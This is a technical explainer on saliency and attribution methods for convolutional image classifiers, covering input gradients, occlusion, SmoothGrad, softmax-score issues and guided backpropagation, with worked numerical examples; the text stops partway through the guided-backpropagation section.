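# Gradient and attribution saliency methods for deep networks: input gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT compared

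## What a saliency map measures

A saliency map is an array with the same shape as a neural network's input that scores each pixel or feature by its importance to one chosen output. For a photograph that a network labels "dog", the map is a picture whose bright regions mark the pixels that mattered most to the label. Some methods give signed scores for how much each feature added to or subtracted from the output. These signed scores are usually called attributions, though many papers use "saliency" and "attribution" loosely.

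In 2012 a convolutional network, described below, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain this success in detail, which led to interest in saliency maps. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without knowing how and why such models work, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. Three methods from the following years work backwards from the output. The input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, uses the same backward calculation but discards negative values during it.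 DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, uses differences from a neutral input.

Gradient and attribution methods are still widely used. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend them for triage, debugging and a first audit of a model. They add that these methods indicate which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the network processes them, and that two methods can explain the same prediction quite differently. The methods disagree partly because "importance" has more than one meaning, and they do not all measure the same one.

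### From pixels to class scores

Zeiler and Fergus's own network is a convenient example of a convolutional classifier. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels by three colours. At each position in the image the network multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

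z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The filter then moves two pixels along, and the network repeats the sum with the same weights. The results form a grid called a feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

Each value next goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the map. Four similar convolutional layers follow, and the last leaves 9,216 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer, turn these into one number per class.

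The network computes a score, or logit, S_c for each class c. The softmax then converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. For example, if the classes "dog", "ball" and "car" have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of "dog" is 0.84. Lowering only the "ball" score to 0 raises the probability of "dog" to 0.94, even though the "dog" score is still 4.

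Saliency methods usually start from a class's score rather than its probability, since the probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. Simonyan and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated artificial images to represent a class. They tried optimising the probability anyway, and the images were less distinct.

### The gradient and backpropagation

The gradient of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. The derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score S changes as xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. One could estimate the gradient by changing each of the 150,528 inputs slightly in turn and rerunning the network each time. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from output to input.

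A network with one ReLU is enough to show the steps. Its inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, its weights are 2 and −1, and its bias is −1. The forward pass gives z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Since z is positive, the ReLU outputs h = 4. The class score is S = 3h = 12.

The backward pass starts at the score. S changes by 3 for every unit of h, so the backward signal at the ReLU's output is 3. The ReLU's slope is 1 wherever z is positive, so the signal passes through unchanged. Multiplying it by the two weights gives the gradient, which is 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 confirms the first value, since z rises to 4.2 and the score to 12.6, a gain of 0.6, or 6 times 0.1.

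If x₁ is lowered to 0.5, the sum z becomes −1 and the ReLU outputs zero, so the score is zero. The slope of the ReLU is also zero here, which stops the backward signal and gives both inputs a gradient of 0. These gradients are correct, because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes around one input, and no tiny change to either input would move the score. A larger change would, since raising x₁ to 2 gives a score of 6.

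In a full network, a unit feeds many others, and the backward pass adds the signals that return along those connections. At a max-pooling step, the signal goes only to the position that supplied the maximum. Training uses the same procedure to compute the derivative of the network's error with respect to its weights, which are then updated. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels.

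*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of techniques for computing derivatives by program, reports that a backward sweep computes all the derivatives of one output with less than six times the computation needed to evaluate the function once, and typically two to three times. This ratio does not depend on the number of inputs. The alternative, forward mode, carries derivatives from the inputs towards the output and needs a separate sweep for each input, as *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains. The backward sweep needs more memory, however, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the sweep reaches them.

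### Occlusion

A more direct way to find out whether part of an image matters is to cover it up. To test whether their classifier located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square hid the face but left the ball in view, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

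Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the occlusion score of a patch as f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced), where f is the output and the replacement is a reference value such as grey. Because the score is an observed change in the output, it requires no theory of what happens between the layers and no access to the network's internals.

Perturbing an image patch by patch takes one forward pass per patch. With non-overlapping squares 8 pixels wide, a 224-by-224 image takes 784 passes, plus one for the unaltered image. Going pixel by pixel takes 50,176. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that perturbation methods can take hours for a single image in the slowest cases.

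Occlusion has two further weaknesses. First, the map depends on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, it concentrates on the main subject only when the squares are large. Second, a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the images in the training set, so some of the drop in the score may come from the unfamiliar square rather than from the loss of what it covers. Occlusion is still a useful check on other methods, but not a definitive one.

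### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures how much the output changes in response to a small change in a feature, while the occlusion score measures how much the feature contributed to the output compared with its absence. The two can rank features differently, even in the simplest model.

Ancona and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

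C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose that x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, so that C is $115,000. Someone with a spare dollar to invest should look at the derivatives, which are 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. By that measure x₂ is far more important. Someone who asks where the $115,000 came from gets the opposite ranking, because the first investment supplied $105,000 of it and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, a slip that its own total exposes.)

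| | x₁ = 100,000 | x₂ = 1,000 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (change in C per extra dollar) | 1.05 | 10 | x₂ |
| Contribution (share of C, against investing nothing) | 105,000 | 10,000 | x₁ |

Both rows are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer local attribution and the second global attribution, and they argue that people who want an explanation usually want global attribution. Local attribution is useful for other tasks. For example, it gives the sensitivities needed to find the smallest change to an image that will make a classifier fail.

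A contribution also depends on the reference value chosen to represent absence. The table assumes that the investor would otherwise have put nothing into each scheme. If the investor would have put $95,000 into the first scheme in any case, the relevant difference for x₁ is only $5,000. Its contribution falls to $5,250, and x₂ ranks first again. Sarpong and Commey reduce the choice of reference to the question "Compared to what?", and for an image the answer is seldom as obvious as zero dollars. A black pixel may represent absence in a scan of white handwriting on black, but in a photograph of a panther it may be strong evidence of the animal.

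In a linear model, multiplying a feature's derivative by the feature's distance from its reference gives its contribution. A network's derivatives change as the input moves, so the same calculation can give the wrong contribution. In the one-ReLU example, the derivative at x₁ = 3 is 6, which suggests a contribution of 18. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 12 to 0, a contribution of only 12, because the ReLU outputs zero once x₁ has fallen to 1 and reducing x₁ further doesn't change the score. Ancona and colleagues point out that the occlusion score with a reference of zero equals the feature's value times its average derivative between zero and that value. Here the derivative is 0 for the first third of that range and 6 for the rest, so the average is 4 and the contribution is 4 × 3 = 12.

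Removing inputs one at a time can also give contributions that don't add up to the total change in the score. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 12 to 15, so x₂ contributes −3. Added to the contribution of 12 from x₁, this gives 9. But setting both inputs to zero lowers the score from 12 to 0, a change of 12. The effect of x₁ depends on whether x₂ is present (12 if it is, 15 if not), and no single removal captures that. Any method that aims to divide the output among the features needs a rule for sharing these joint effects, and different rules give different maps.

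Confusing sensitivity with evidence can lead a viewer to misread a saliency map of an image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster, in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity map highlights pixels on the flowers. Changing those pixels to reveal the hidden parts of the rooster would probably raise the score, so the map is reasonable as a measure of sensitivity. But a viewer who reads it as a map of the evidence will wrongly conclude that the network uses flowers as evidence of roosters.

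The input gradient measures sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues say its magnitude indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most. They also expected these pixels to coincide with the object's location, a separate assumption that the rooster example gives reason to doubt. DeepLIFT measures contribution. It takes the difference between the output and the output at a reference input, and divides that difference among the features. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing gradients as measures of local sensitivity and including DeepLIFT among the methods that split a prediction into contributions.

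Strictly speaking, a guided backpropagation map shows neither the sensitivity of the score to a pixel nor the pixel's contribution to it. The method is a backward pass with an altered rule at the ReLUs, and Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. They wanted to display the part of an image that most strongly activates a chosen unit, which sounds like measuring contribution, but their method does not compare the input with a reference. Shrikumar and colleagues class guided backpropagation with plain gradients, as a method that describes only the output's local behaviour.

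## Input gradients (Simonyan et al. 2014)

The input-gradient method treats a network as a linear model in the neighbourhood of one image. Suppose that the score for class c really were linear in the pixels:

S_c(I) = w·I + b

Here I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·I is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Changing a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large effect on the score, so Simonyan and colleagues take the size of the weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed list of weights. But near a particular image I₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a linear function:

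S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The terms without I combine into a constant, b = S_c(I₀) − w·I₀, which restores the form w·I + b. The weights are now the gradient, and they differ from image to image. For the one-ReLU network above, the expansion at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 is 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3. This is exact as long as the ReLU's input stays positive, and wrong once it turns negative. A full network has many ReLUs, so even a small change to a photograph can switch some of them on or off and change the weights.

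Simonyan and colleagues credit an earlier use of gradients to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009; journal version 2010). Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability, including its signs, and meant the definition to apply to any classifier. If a classifier gave no probabilities, they fitted a smooth approximation to it and took the gradient of that. In one example, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, and the gradients for the two point in opposite directions because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones.

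### The procedure

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a convolutional network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class score S_c, normally the highest.
2. Backpropagate from S_c to the pixels. This gives three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
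4. Keep the largest of the three values as the pixel's saliency.
5. Do the same for 10 cropped and mirrored versions of the image, and average the maps.

For a single crop, the saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is therefore

M_ij = max over colours k of |∂S_c/∂I_ijk|

Each crop needs only one backward pass, which differs from the pass in Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet only at the ReLUs.

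Steps 3 and 4 discard information. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.4 for blue, its saliency is 0.7. The map no longer shows that more green would lower the score, or that brightening all three colours equally would barely change it, since the derivatives add up to −0.1. In the iris example, taking absolute values would erase the difference between petals that are too small and petals that are too large.

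However, dropping the sign makes sense for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background may have negative derivatives where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white on black, the sign has a constant meaning and is worth keeping. They also found that a few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, so a map can look almost entirely black unless one caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile.

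### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the salient pixels lie on the object by entering the ILSVRC-2013 localisation challenge, part of the yearly ImageNet contest. Entrants had five guesses to name the object in each picture and draw a box around it. The network had learned only from image labels, with no boxes.

Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects. They note that a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so a simple threshold could miss the rest. They therefore used the map to seed a colour segmentation. Pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency served as examples of the object's colours, and pixels below the 30% quantile as examples of the background's. They fitted a colour model to each set, and the GraphCut algorithm then divided the image into object and background. The box enclosed the largest connected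 piece of the object. They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes.

| Entry | Training for localisation | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2013 | Supervised | 29.9% |
| Saliency map with GraphCut, 2013 | Image labels only | 46.4% |
| Simonyan and colleagues' own entry, 2012 | Supervised | 50.0% |

The entry got more than half the images right without training on any boxes, which is evidence that large gradients often fall on the object. The comparison with 2012 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both contests used the same dataset, but the 2012 entry used an older kind of image features, so part of the improvement may come from naming objects better rather than from placing boxes better. GraphCut also contributed to the accuracy, and Simonyan and colleagues don't report how well it performs with seeds from another source, such as the centre of the picture,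 where photographers tend to put their subject.

Even a perfect result would not show how the network recognised the object. In the challenge, a map scores well if it highlights the dog, whether the network relied on the dog's ears, its fur or the lawn behind it. If a network classified dogs by the lawn, a faithful map would highlight the lawn and score poorly. A method that outlined objects regardless of what the network had learned would score very well, so later researchers tested maps on networks with randomised weights.

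### Why the maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps are usually grainy. Smilkov and colleagues show a map for the class "gazelle" in which bright pixels are scattered over the picture and match the animal only roughly. They consider that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or that the derivatives might fluctuate so sharply that their values at any one image mean little.

To look for such fluctuations, they gradually moved an image towards a copy with a tiny amount of random noise added. A person could not tell the two apart, and the network correctly classified every image along the way. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

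Balduzzi et al. (2017) explain in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* how ReLU networks can produce this behaviour. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and zero otherwise. Changing the input switches some ReLUs on or off, which adds some paths to the sum and removes others.

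Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both of two different inputs. Each unit on a path that is active for the first input therefore has a one-in-two chance of being on for the second, so after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. With random weights, the paths they don't share contribute unrelated amounts, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 after 10 layers.

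They illustrated this by computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs for networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLUs per layer. With a single hidden layer, the gradient changes gradually with the input. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. The effect is much weaker in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. With suitable rescaling, the predicted correlation in a 100-layer residual network is still 0.7. Convolutional networks of up to 50 layers showed the same contrast on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

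This analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease as a network learns. They were trying to explain why deep networks are hard to train, not why saliency maps are grainy. Because the theorem is about gradients at different inputs, it helps explain why two nearly identical photographs can have different maps, but is less helpful in explaining why neighbouring pixels in one map differ.

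More recent experiments on trained networks suggest that some of the graininess comes from the function the network has learned. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks in which they replaced the ReLU with progressively smoother versions. They measured graininess by the average spatial frequency of the gradient map, which is higher when values change abruptly from pixel to pixel. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, a smooth ReLU lowered this figure from 0.390 to 0.202 in their units. Both sets of maps were plain gradients, so the difference came from the networks. They conclude that a noisy map reflects a ReLU network's reliance on fine detail, which supports the first of Smilkov and colleagues' explanations. If they are right, denoising the map may remove accurate information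 about the network.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_c(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

M_c is the gradient of the class score, and each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between a clean map and a recognisable one, and that using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference, so the method needs about 50 backward passes instead of one. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps cleaner, and the two techniques worked best together.

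Averaging changes the function that the map describes. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original network's average output over the noisy copies. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging. In the one-ReLU network at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, for example, the ReLU is off and both gradients are 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each input, the ReLU turns on in about 19% of the copies, so the averaged gradients are about 1.1 and −0.6. These values reflect the effect the inputs would have after a somewhat larger change, rather than the original network's sensitivities at that point.

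Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports scores of 0.556 for plain gradients and 0.789 for SmoothGrad on the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest value falls on the object. SmoothGrad also did better on pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of their saliency and tracks the output, scoring 5.17 against 5.91 in one setting (lower is better). The improvement is therefore not only visual, although the pointing game has the same limitation as the localisation challenge.

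Mehrpanah and colleagues also suggest that SmoothGrad may make maps less faithful to the original network. They measure this roughly by the change in a map's average frequency. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 on their Imagenette network and from 0.263 to 0.247 on a standard residual network, and barely changed it on a vision transformer. These drops don't prove a loss of faithfulness, because the lost detail may not have mattered to the prediction. The noise SmoothGrad adds can also push pixels outside the valid brightness range, which the network wasn't trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the probability of such samples at up to 12.6% and identifies them as a source of additional noise in the maps.

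### Adding one function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem that no amount of smoothing can solve. Take any function g of the image and add it to all of the class scores:

S̃_c(I) = S_c(I) + g(I), for every class c

Adding the same function g of the image to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g). This factor cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

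For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "dog", "ball" and "car" give "dog" a probability of 0.84. Suppose we add g to every score, where g is five times the brightness of the top-left pixel. The derivative of every score with respect to that pixel rises by 5, so the pixel may become the brightest spot on the "dog" map. Yet the new network gives exactly the same probabilities as the old one for any picture.

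*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding a term that depends on the top-left units of the last pooling layer. The maps were meant to locate a soccer ball and came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a late layer's feature maps. The maps based on pre-softmax scores became strongly distorted, while those based on probabilities did not change.

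Someone could tamper with a network in this way to hide what it relies on. The same change might also arise by accident during training, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly control g. Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could in principle yield networks with the same probabilities and very different score gradients.

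The gradient is still correct, since the corner pixel does affect the "dog" score of the altered network. But most people who look at a map want to know why the network chose "dog" over the other classes, and a term common to all the scores does not affect that choice. The argument does not show how large this common term is in ordinary networks, though the localisation result suggests that it is not usually large enough to outweigh everything else.

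### Probabilities and score differences

Two alternatives remove g completely. The first is the gradient of the difference between two scores, such as "dog" minus "ball", in which g cancels by subtraction. The second is the gradient of the probability, which Baehrens and colleagues had used from the start. Lerma and Lucas derive it from the softmax:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ · ∂Sₖ/∂x)

The sum runs over all classes, including c. If g adds the same amount to every derivative, it adds that amount to the sum as well, because the probabilities total 1, and the two cancel. A little algebra separates the class from its rivals:

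∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (1 − p_c) · (∂S_c/∂x − average of the rivals' derivatives)

The average weights each rival class in proportion to its probability. A probability gradient therefore contrasts the chosen class with its most likely rivals, and with two classes it is the gradient of the score difference, rescaled. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM and notes that when a map for one class also highlights an object of another class, the subtraction removes the second object.

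The factor p_c · (1 − p_c) is a problem when the network is confident. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the "dog" score at a rate of 3 per unit and the "ball" score at a rate of 1, and leaves the "car" score unchanged.

| Gradient for this pixel | Scores 4, 2, 1 | Same, with 5 × the pixel added to every score | "Dog" score raised to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" score | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| "Dog" minus "ball" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
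| "Dog" probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00002 |

Within one image this factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map for display would restore its contrast. But Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when gradients are this close to zero, random effects of training can easily outweigh them. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, so applying it to probabilities would give the most weight to the copies the network is least sure about. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend using probabilities, except with methods, such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients tend to vanish. Using the logarithm of the probability only partly helps, because it removes the factor p_c but keeps 1 − p_c, the part that vanishes.

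A score difference keeps its size and is unaffected by g, so it is the safer choice for a confident network. However, one has to pick the rival class, and "why dog rather than ball?" may have a different answer from "why dog rather than wolf?". Simonyan and colleagues objected to using probabilities to generate their artificial class images, but an explanation of a choice among classes should include the influence of the other scores.

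Neither alternative solves the problem of rapid fluctuations. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the training loss changes it by at most ε but can change its gradient by up to m·ε for each input. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by 10. Unlike g, the ripple changes the probabilities, though hardly noticeably.

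### Which networks have informative gradients

Ordinary training constrains the score gradients very little, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why these gradients show recognisable structure at all. They suggest that a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like, so its gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version added a training term that improved this implicit model, a second added a term that worsened it, and a third added a penalty on large gradients.

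They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked least important and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least with the maps from the first and third networks and most with those from the second. Surprisingly, the gradients of the first and third networks identified the pixels unimportant to the original network better than its own gradients did. This suggests that gradient maps are useful partly because they contain information about images in general, such as where the background is, rather than about the particular network. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, however, because a penalty on large gradients also makes the network smoother. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78.0% to 76.6%.

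*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests standard networks more directly. Its test, DiffROAR, retrains networks on the pixels that a map ranks highest and on those it ranks lowest, to compare how much predictive information each set contains. The gradients of standard networks did not reliably rank informative pixels above the others. The proposed reason is "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also marks places where useful features appear in other images. The test assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original.

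Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, produces much cleaner gradient maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. With the linear score w·I + b, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. To resist the attack, training has to keep this sum small, and a penalty on a sum of absolute values tends to set many weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a corresponding result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They show that training on a closely related objective selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one with low complexity and a small average sum of absolute derivatives, as the data and the number of units grow and the permitted alteration shrinks.

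The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but in their experiments adversarial training also gave a 50-layer residual network sparser maps on ImageNet. Sparse maps are easier to read, and a small gradient at a pixel means that training has made the network robust to small changes there. But these maps describe the adversarially trained network, so they can't show what an ordinarily trained classifier relies on.

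## Guided backpropagation (Springenberg et al. 2015)

Guided backpropagation combines the input gradient with an older method, DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus developed to see what the feature maps inside a classifier respond to. They ran an image through the network, picked one strong value in a feature map, set every other value in that layer to zero and sent the remaining signal back to the pixels. This produced a picture of the pattern that activated that unit. For one feature map in the fifth layer, the image patches that produced the highest values seemed to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures showed that the map responded to grass in the background.

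DeconvNet takes the signal back through each layer in three steps:

1. Unpooling. The output of a max-pooling layer doesn't show where its values came from. DeconvNet therefore records the position of each maximum, known as a switch, during the forward pass. On the way back, it places the signal at that position and puts zeros elsewhere.
2. Rectification. A ReLU sets the negative values in the signal to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps never contain negative values in the forward pass, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't either.
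3. Filtering. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value back over the positions that fed into it.

Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to improve a network. When they applied DeconvNet to the design that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, they saw artefacts caused by the large four-pixel steps of its first-layer filters. They shortened the steps to two pixels and shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the new network classified images more accurately. They also checked the pictures using occlusion. Covering the region shown in a picture sharply reduced the feature map's activity, so the picture did show what the feature map was responding to. However, what a feature map responds to does not always determine the class, as the earlier example of the car's text and wheel shows.

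Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with backpropagation layer by layer and showed that they differ only at the ReLUs. Both use flipped filters at convolutional layers, and backpropagation handles max pooling the same way DeconvNet does with its switches.

### Three rules for a ReLU

Let z be the value that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, R the backward signal that arrives from the layer above, and T the signal that the method passes down. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three rules are

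- Input gradient: T = R · 1[z > 0]
- DeconvNet: T = R · 1[R > 0]
- Guided backpropagation: T = R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0]

The table below shows them applied to a layer of nine ReLUs in a 3-by-3 grid. Each table row is one row of the grid.

| Forward input z | Backward signal R | Input gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −2, 1 | 2, 5, −3 | 2, 0, −3 | 2, 5, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
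| −1, 3, 2 | −1, 1, −2 | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 4, −6, 3 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 0 |

The top middle unit had an input of −2, so it was off in the forward pass. The gradient there is 0, but DeconvNet passes on the full signal of 5. The top right unit was on, and its signal of −3 means more activity in it would lower the score. The gradient keeps this value, but DeconvNet sets it to 0. Guided backpropagation keeps a signal only if the unit was on and more activity in it would raise the score, which leaves three of the nine values.

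The gradient's mask comes from the forward pass, so it depends on the image, while DeconvNet's mask comes from the layers above. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes DeconvNet's kind of mask as a way to find the pixels that had a beneficial effect on the chosen unit.

### A network without switches

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because they had built a network without max pooling. They mainly wanted to find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary, and they replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer whose filters move two positions at a time. Their ImageNet version had 12 convolutional layers. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of images, compared with 40.7% for the 2012 ImageNet winner, which had six times as many weights.

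A network without pooling has no switches, and DeconvNet's ReLU rule does not use the forward pass either. DeconvNet therefore produces the same picture for a given unit whatever the input image. This was an advantage in the first three layers, where the pictures showed the patterns the filters had learned. In higher layers, DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure.

Springenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to what the layers learn. A unit in a low layer responds to something close to a single pattern, which one picture can show. A unit in a high layer may respond to dogs in many poses, and no single picture represents them all. The backward pass therefore needs information from the input photograph to produce a clear picture of the particular dog in it.

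Guided backpropagation makes the backward pass depend on the image again through the condition z > 0, so the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the switches. Dogs in different poses activate different ReLUs in the lower layers, and the signal can return only through the ones that the dog in the image activated.

### The original comparison

To compare all three methods on the same network, Springenberg and colleagues replaced its stride of 2 with 2-by-2 max pooling after training, which gave DeconvNet the switches it needed. They produced pictures from the single largest value in the last convolutional layer and in the layer just before the softmax, then compared them by eye. Guided backpropagation gave much clearer pictures than the other two methods. It worked equally well with and without switches, whereas DeconvNet failed completely without them.

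Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this test was unfair to DeconvNet because the network had been trained without pooling. As a control, they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a standard network trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than DeconvNet.

Springenberg et al. published pictures for only a handful of photographs and did not measure their quality numerically. Clear pictures are also weak evidence that a method explains a network, since a method that copied the photograph would produce the clearest picture. Because they always started from the most active unit, the comparison could not show whether starting from a different class would change the picture.

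### What happens when negative signals disappear

A negative backward signal marks a unit whose activity lowers the class score. Guided backpropagation drops these signals, so the values it produces are not derivatives of the score and can have the wrong sign.

Suppose the earlier one-ReLU network gains a second ReLU that counts against the class:

- z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1
- z₂ = 3x₁ − 6
- S = 3h₁ − 3h₂

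Here h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, they are 4 and 3, so the score is 12 − 9 = 3. The backward signal is 3 at the first ReLU and −3 at the second. The gradient for x₁ sums the contributions through both ReLUs, 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −3, and the gradient for x₂ is 3 × (−1) = −3. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal at the second ReLU to zero, so the value for x₁ is 6 and the value for x₂ is still −3.

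Raising x₁ to 3.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.7, as the gradient predicts. The guided value of 6 wrongly suggests that the score would rise. It is the gradient of the same network without the second ReLU.

The guided value for x₂ is negative even though the method drops negative signals. The last mask acts at the first layer's ReLUs, and the signal then passes through that layer's weights, which can be negative. A negative value in a guided map therefore does not measure the evidence against a class, most of which the method may have removed in higher layers.

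Guided backpropagation also discards some evidence in favour of the class. Suppose a unit for pointed ears lowers the "dog" score, and a unit for floppy ears lowers the activity of the pointed-ear unit. Floppy ears then raise the "dog" score indirectly, and ordinary backpropagation multiplies the two negative effects to give a positive one. Guided backpropagation sets the negative gradient at the pointed-ear unit to zero, so this route contributes nothing to the map.

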